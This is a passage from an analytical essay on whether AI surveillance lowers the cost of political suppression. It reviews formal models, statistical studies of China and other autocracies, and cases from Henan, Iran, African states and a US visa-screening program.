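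A government whose responses cost it so little would have reason to lower its cutoff and act on weaker suspicions. More innocent people would then be affected, even as the cost of suppression fell. But throttling harms a real opponent less than prison does, and people may detect it if enough of them compare their experiences. Errors are harder to hide when the penalty is visible, as with the health codes that kept people in China from traveling.

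Human review could also reduce mistakes, but Anastasopoulos and Lian object that alerts pile up faster than analysts can read them. AI could do some of the reviewing. If a second check wrongly confirmed only 1 percent of the 10,000 innocent people, about 100 would still be flagged. That calculation requires the two checks to make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the same messages and location records.

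### Evasion and unreliable data

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons why the dilemma will persist. One is that people adapt once they learn which words, contacts or movements attract attention. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or meet in person. A model trained on last year's behavior then relies on signals that careful opponents no longer send, so the authorities have to keep retraining it.

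This is a real obstacle, but a group that gives up phones and public posts to evade surveillance becomes harder to join as well as harder to find. In Dragu and Lupu's terms, surveillance has raised the opposition's cost of organizing even when it identifies nobody.

The other reason is bad data. Local officials who want to look competent may hide unrest or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors demand stability or vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have a motive to overstate their accuracy, and frightened citizens pretend to be loyal. AI trained on such records can give a ruler numbers that look precise but are wrong.

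*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models the problem of feigned loyalty. More repression makes displays of support less informative, but it also makes the security forces cheaper to mobilize, since they are already on the payroll. If a ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular, and the public would appear supportive half the time even if the ruler were unpopular, a ruler who sees signs of support can be only 57 percent sure that they are genuine. Mobilizing the security forces is safe but may waste money, while doing nothing carries a 43 percent risk of losing office if the opposition mounts a challenge.

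Gehlbach and colleagues find that very repressive rulers still mobilize when they have less information, because they can do so easily, while moderately repressive ones may gamble on not mobilizing. Less information therefore doesn't always make a ruler less secure. They also find that holding a rigged election can help a ruler survive if the ruler could still lose it. If opponents will act only when they think there is more than a 30 percent chance that the ruler is unpopular, the best-designed election raises the ruler's chance of survival from 57 to 82 percent, because a win persuades them not to act.

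So some autocrats have a reason to allow limited competition. That reason would be weaker if AI gave both the ruler and the opposition an accurate picture of public opinion. Dragu and Lupu think digital communication may already let governments such as China's read complaints while blocking attempts to organize, at least for a time. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI mostly hides autocrats' long-standing ignorance of public opinion. The disagreement depends partly on the type of data. Officials can falsify a report on local morale more easily than the location records of a million phones, but location records reveal less about what people think.

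### Silence without punishment

Inaccurate surveillance can still work as long as people fear it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff," after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. They expect the fear to fade once people see the system make mistakes.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models how such fear affects what people say. Each person has a level of dissent they would like to express and a *boldness*, which is how much they value speaking freely compared with avoiding punishment. The authority sets how much dissent it tolerates, how closely it watches and how severely it punishes. It wants little dissent, but punishing people is a burden to it.

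Suppose people with boldness 2 face a fixed punishment of 1 for any dissent above a tolerated level of 0.2. If the authority's surveillance is at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, those whose desired dissent is between 0.2 and 0.6 retreat to the tolerated level, and those above 0.6 speak their minds. Perfect surveillance raises that threshold to 0.7. Doubling the punishment, with surveillance still at 0.5, silences everyone this bold, so in this example harsher penalties suppress more dissent than better monitoring.

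Daymude and colleagues prove that, in their model, an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, observing all of it, and threatening a punishment severe enough to deter the boldest person. If people believe the threat, the authority never has to carry it out, and suppression costs it nothing. The result depends on the assumption that surveillance has no cost, since the model counts only punishment as a cost to the authority. That assumption would have been unrealistic for most of history, but AI makes it less so.

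A real government would not know everyone's boldness and could hardly impose such a policy overnight. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated an authority that starts out moderate, makes small random changes and keeps those that lower its total costs. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority first relaxed its rules until it tolerated everything. It then gradually tightened them, and by round 5,000 it had suppressed nearly all dissent. If each round lasts a day, the whole process took almost 14 years. When the population was bold enough and had a moderate desire to dissent, the authority almost never moved to suppression and instead settled on tolerating practically everyone.

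Of these models, this one comes closest to Dahl's Axiom 2. Early defiance raises the cost of punishment, and the authority gives up on it. However, dissent in the model is only speech, and the authority cannot lose office. The Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026) adds that the researchers left out people who support the authority and had no empirical data to test the model.

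### Repression that nobody sees

If a government deters dissent or arrests organizers early, outsiders see fewer beatings and mass arrests. Dragu and Lupu warn that a fall in violent abuses may partly reflect better prevention of dissent. Titova, Canen and colleagues add in *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2026) that governments can hide their repression.

In their model, activists decide whether to organize. The regime can give in to them, repress them openly, or repress them and pay to conceal it. The public sees concessions and open repression but cannot distinguish hidden repression from a period when activists did not organize. It then decides whether to protest. The regime has a reason to hide repression because the public would learn from it that activists have organized and that a protest could therefore succeed.

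When concealment gets easier, total repression can rise while visible repression falls. Titova and colleagues looked for this substitution of hidden for visible repression in Brazil under military rule. For 1964 to 1979, they compared political killings, which a truth commission documented decades later, with the share of submitted books that the regime openly censored. The correlation was −0.45, so years with more hidden killings tended to have less open censorship. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only sixteen years and killings and book bans are very different things.

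Concealing repression is one of the costs of suppression, and automated censorship could make it easier. Titova and colleagues point out that better detection by outsiders would make it harder, and AI might help there too, for example by searching satellite images for new prison camps. If concealment improves more than detection, a researcher who counts reported arrests could mistake a more repressive government for a more tolerant one.

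The proposed remedy is to estimate total repression from visible repression and opinion surveys. For Russia between 2020 and 2025, the estimate stays close to its maximum throughout, while visible repression rises. Much of this results from the formula, which gives a score near the maximum whenever opinion of the opposition barely changes. It also gives the maximum score to any month without visible repression, so it cannot distinguish a government that hides all its repression from one that does not repress at all.

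### What the models can settle

A model can show that an argument is invalid with a single consistent case, however artificial, in which the premise is true and the conclusion is false. Dragu and Lupu describe a case in which a technology helps activists and governments repress more, so the fact that a technology helps activists does not imply that governments will repress less.

Models alone cannot show where real countries stand. Dragu and Lupu's *t* has no units, so nobody can tell whether a given government is at 0.5, where more technology would soon make it safer, or already at 2. In the simulations in Gomes's *AI-tocracy dynamics* (2026), deeply autocratic regimes prosper alongside fast progress in AI if their surveillance works well, but their output falls if it works badly. Both results depend on quantities that have to be measured. These models also treat the government as a single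 actor, so none of them includes police who refuse orders.

The models give different results when an opposition becomes more determined. Dragu and Lupu's government represses more, while the authority in Daymude and colleagues' model may give up and tolerate dissent. This is because Dragu and Lupu's government loses everything if the opposition wins, whereas the other authority only has to put up with criticism. Dahl would have attributed the difference to the costs of toleration, and it suggests a comparison researchers could make with real data. A bolder opposition should win more toleration where leaders can expect a safe retirement after losing office, and provoke more preventive arrests where they expect prison.

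## What statistical studies and country cases show

Most statistical studies of surveillance and dissent measure protest, which can fall without any loss of pluralism. China, for example, had no lawful opposition to lose when its police began buying facial recognition. A drop in protest, the longer survival of an autocracy and the loss of lawful opposition are three separate outcomes. The studies with the best data cover years up to 2020, so they concern cameras, databases and internet filters and provide little evidence about language models.

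### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched news data on 9,267 episodes of unrest in China (protests, public demands and threats) with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture (the level of government below a province).

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather to predict unrest. Storms can keep people at home, while extreme conditions can cause hardship that leads them to protest. The researchers predicted each prefecture's unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether the same weather produced less unrest where the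 police already had more AI.

One standard deviation more police AI (roughly, a typical difference between prefectures) cut the effect of weather that favors unrest by a quarter, and AI combined with new cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of richer or better-run local governments.

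The estimate is imprecise, though. With all the statistical controls included, the margin of error runs from a cut of about 2 percent to one of about 54 percent. It also measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not the total amount of unrest. In average weather, the estimates imply more unrest where police had built up large stocks of both AI and cameras, perhaps because they had bought them expecting trouble. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

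The study also has some direct evidence on the costs of suppression. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, so the technology seems to have reduced the need for officers, at least on patrols. The AI firms benefited too. Two years after a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, and its chance of starting to export had tripled. Through these exports, one government's purchases may lower the costs of suppression for other governments.

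### More arrests and slower welfare growth

Suppression can become cheaper through lower welfare spending, even if the police budget does not shrink. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from a ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens and so has to keep the whole population content with welfare and public services. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

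To test this, Xu studied the Golden Shield, a Chinese police network of population databases, identity scanners and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished its first phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Counties in the early group then spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others, depending on the statistical method, and their welfare spending grew more slowly. The shortfall in welfare and other public spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so that alone doesn't explain it.

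A later phase put street cameras into 660 pilot counties and districts. Human rights groups recorded a national average of 0.13 political detentions per county each year, and the cameras added about 0.1, nearly doubling the number. The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most activists, or that activists had learned to hide. The other counties may also have had their own cameras by then.

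These results fit Dahl's Axiom 2 because local governments suppressed more once suppression became easier. They also show why total police spending is a poor measure of the cost of suppression. If each arrest becomes cheaper, a government may make so many more arrests that its police spending rises.

Most of the technology Xu studied was not AI, and the detention records include only people whose cases reached the outside world. The study also provides little evidence about toleration, because what it shows is a change in how the government kept its monopoly on power. A citizen who gets a pension instead of a police visit still cannot vote for another party.

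Public backlash is another cost of suppression, and digital surveillance may provoke less of it than older methods. Xu (2022) drew on experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion, and found that digital surveillance deters political participation. Xu also argued that it can spread quickly because people hardly notice it. But Chen and Zhan (2025) propose in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* that public reactions depend on both how intrusive a measure is and whether people realize that the state means to control them. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, they argue that surveillance makes people more obedient at first, but that the effect weakens as people get used to it and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. If so, a study that follows a new system for only a year or two would overstate how effective the system is at suppression.

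### Protest and survival in other autocracies

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) extends the evidence beyond China by comparing dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. Its index combines experts' ratings of six practices, including social media monitoring, internet filtering and shutdowns. One unit on the index is a little more than a standard deviation.

| Outcome in a given year | Average chance | Estimated effect of one more unit of digital repression |
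|---|---|---|
| At least one antigovernment protest | 58% | 4 to 6 percentage points lower |
| Regime collapse, comparing different regimes | 3.7% | about 1.3 points lower |
| Regime collapse, following the same regime over time | 3.7% | close to zero |

The evidence that digital repression reduces protest is much stronger than the evidence that it prolongs autocracies. Regimes with more digital repression collapsed less often, but the result was not statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used two other standard methods. When a regime increased its digital repression, its chance of survival did not measurably change. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. Regimes that survive also have more time to build up their digital tools, which could make the tools look more useful than they are.

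The same researchers, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, made a bolder claim in a magazine essay, *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*. They wrote that digital autocracies had become "far more durable," and noted that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and almost 25 afterward. Many other things changed around 2000, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of technology.

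Preventing protest blocks only one of the ways autocracies end. By the essay's count, protests brought down 10 of the 44 autocracies that fell between 2000 and 2017, while 19 lost power through elections, many of them after mass protests. The rest fell to coups and other causes.

Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased digital repression, torture and political killings tended to increase as well. They think better information lets governments choose their victims more carefully, which reduces the backlash that indiscriminate violence provokes. In Egypt, for instance, the authorities reportedly planted software on dissidents' phones and used it to help arrest at least 33 opposition figures. On this account, the technology also lowers the cost of violent suppression, so governments use more violence.

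Daminov compared 83 non-democratic regimes and notes that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some less advanced ones use much more. That counts against a simple rule that better technology brings more hidden repression. But expert ratings can miss repression that a government hides well, so a low score may not mean there is little of it.

Statistical evidence on the loss of pluralism where it already existed is limited. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report in their essay that digital tools are associated with a higher risk of democratic decline in fragile democracies, but they give no figures. Buying the tools may be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause, because the buyers may be leaders who already plan to weaken their opponents.

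### Elections as a test of the axioms

Few researchers have tried to test Dahl's axioms across countries. The closest attempts build on Lindberg's argument in *Democratization by Elections?* that repeated elections change the costs rulers expect from suppression and toleration. If he is right, countries that keep holding elections, even flawed ones, should often become more democratic.

Before running their own global test for 1900 to 2012, Edgell, Mechkova and colleagues (2015) reviewed earlier studies in *When and Where do Elections Matter?* Those studies had found that uninterrupted elections helped democracy worldwide and in sub-Saharan Africa, but the findings for Latin America and postcommunist Europe were negative. The effect of elections is also hard to measure because a country that is fairly democratic one year usually remains so the next. If a model ignores this, its estimate of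 the effect can include progress that would have happened anyway.

Even a consistent positive result would support Axiom 3 only indirectly. Counting elections doesn't measure the costs of suppression or toleration, and elections can help democracy for other reasons, such as giving parties practice in organizing. No cross-national study appears to measure both costs and relate the difference between them to later toleration. The country cases can't replace such a study, but they show which costs changed.

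### China: individuals and crowds

In 2022, depositors in Henan province lost access to their savings in a banking scandal and planned to travel to protest. As Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' pandemic health codes red, which barred them from traveling. Changing a code's color takes hardly any AI, but the episode shows that automation can reduce the cost of enforcement as well as monitoring. Under the Golden Shield, when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who still had to send officers. With a red code, staff already scanning codes at any checkpoint could stop the traveler.

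But the officials had used a public health system for a political purpose, and this damaged trust in the codes once it became known. Anastasopoulos and Lian see such abuses as one source of the anger behind the White Paper protests that November, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. A blank sheet has no words for a censor to search for, and arresting someone for holding one looks absurd.

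On December 7 the government lifted most of its pandemic restrictions, partly because of the protests and partly because of economic strain. It later detained or pressured some of the participants and suppressed discussion of the protests. In Dahl's terms the government did not move toward toleration, because it changed a policy without allowing political competition. The case suggests that surveillance helps a government much more against individuals, including protesters who have gone home, than against a crowd.

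AI has also cut the costs of censorship unevenly. Software can remove huge numbers of posts, but since 2022 China has required large platforms to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the state, and its rules for generative AI call for human review of politically sensitive functions. Part of the saving is therefore spent on supervision. Censorship can also attract attention, because a post may spread widely within hours, and readers infer from its sudden disappearance that it mattered.

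Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, a project that tracks protests, as evidence that public dissent in China has kept rising despite growing digital control. This is consistent with *AI-tocracy*, since a technology can keep unrest lower than it would otherwise have been even as wage theft, land seizures and pollution push it up. The count may also rise because observers get better at finding protests. In either case, the number of marches over unpaid wages is weak evidence about pluralism, because such marches are very different from a lawful opposition party.

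### Iran: cheap monitoring and costly violence

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke the dress code. Checking every passerby would once have required many officers. The cameras reduced the number needed, but many women kept defying the rule in public.

They did even less against the uprising of January 2026, when millions protested across all 31 provinces, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. The government put it down with gunfire and foreign militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand."

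Dahl's axioms fit this outcome only under certain assumptions about the costs. Killing thousands of people is a high-cost form of suppression, but Iran's government chose it, presumably because its leaders expected to lose everything if they gave way. Under Axiom 3, the costs of toleration would then have been even higher than the costs of suppression. The use of foreign fighters may also indicate that the leaders did not fully trust their own forces to shoot, although they could have had other reasons. If they did lack that trust, the cost that mattered most was the risk of disobedience, which the cameras did nothing to reduce. Iran is evidence that an autocracy can survive even when its AI fails to prevent protest, so it is a mistake to credit the technology with the regime's survival.

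### African governments: buying what they could not build

East Germany's secret police had about one spy for every 66 citizens. In Chad under Hissène Habré, the ratio was about one to 10,000, according to Kendall-Taylor and colleagues. A government like Habré's could not have watched most of its people. Imported technology removes much of that obstacle, since a small trained staff can run a system that someone else designed.

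The often-repeated figure of $2 billion in surveillance spending by African governments comes from a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research center, and the African Digital Rights Network. It measures what governments paid and doesn't by itself show how many opponents they found or silenced. Governments also buy cameras to fight crime. But once a government has paid for a system, watching one more person costs very little, so high spending today can lower the cost of suppression later.

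In 2019, reports emerged that Uganda's government was using technology from the Chinese company Huawei to hack the social media accounts and messages of political opponents. Israeli and Italian firms had also sold the government surveillance software. Uganda's opposition parties run in elections under heavy pressure, so surveillance there can reduce existing contestation, whereas in China it mostly prevents contestation from appearing.

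Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to matter most in countries that are only partly democratic or are becoming less so. China spent decades building networks of neighborhood committees and informants before it added AI, and AI changed less than many people feared. A government without such networks gains more from a ready-made system. This argument is plausible and bears most directly on the loss of pluralism, but it still needs to be tested by comparing similar countries before and after they bought the technology.

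### The United States: a program aimed at noncitizens

In March 2025, the news site Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The program, called "Catch and Revoke," would revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Reading so many accounts by hand would have taken a large staff, so here too AI lowered the cost of monitoring.

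Enforcement against foreign students was already easy. Officials can revoke a visa without a criminal trial, and the students cannot vote against them. Much of what deters suppression in an established democracy therefore protects these students only weakly. Officials still met some resistance in court. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech.

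Of the three outcomes, this case is relevant to the loss of pluralism, but only marginally. The program could frighten foreign students out of joining protests or campus groups, and might make citizens who work with them more cautious, but it did not stop any party from competing for office. How much the program depended on AI is also unclear, since officials can find well-known activists through news reports or tips from the activists' opponents. The public knows about the program because American reporters could write about it and the people it threatened could sue. In a country without a free press or independent courts, a government could run a similar program for years before anyone outside found out.
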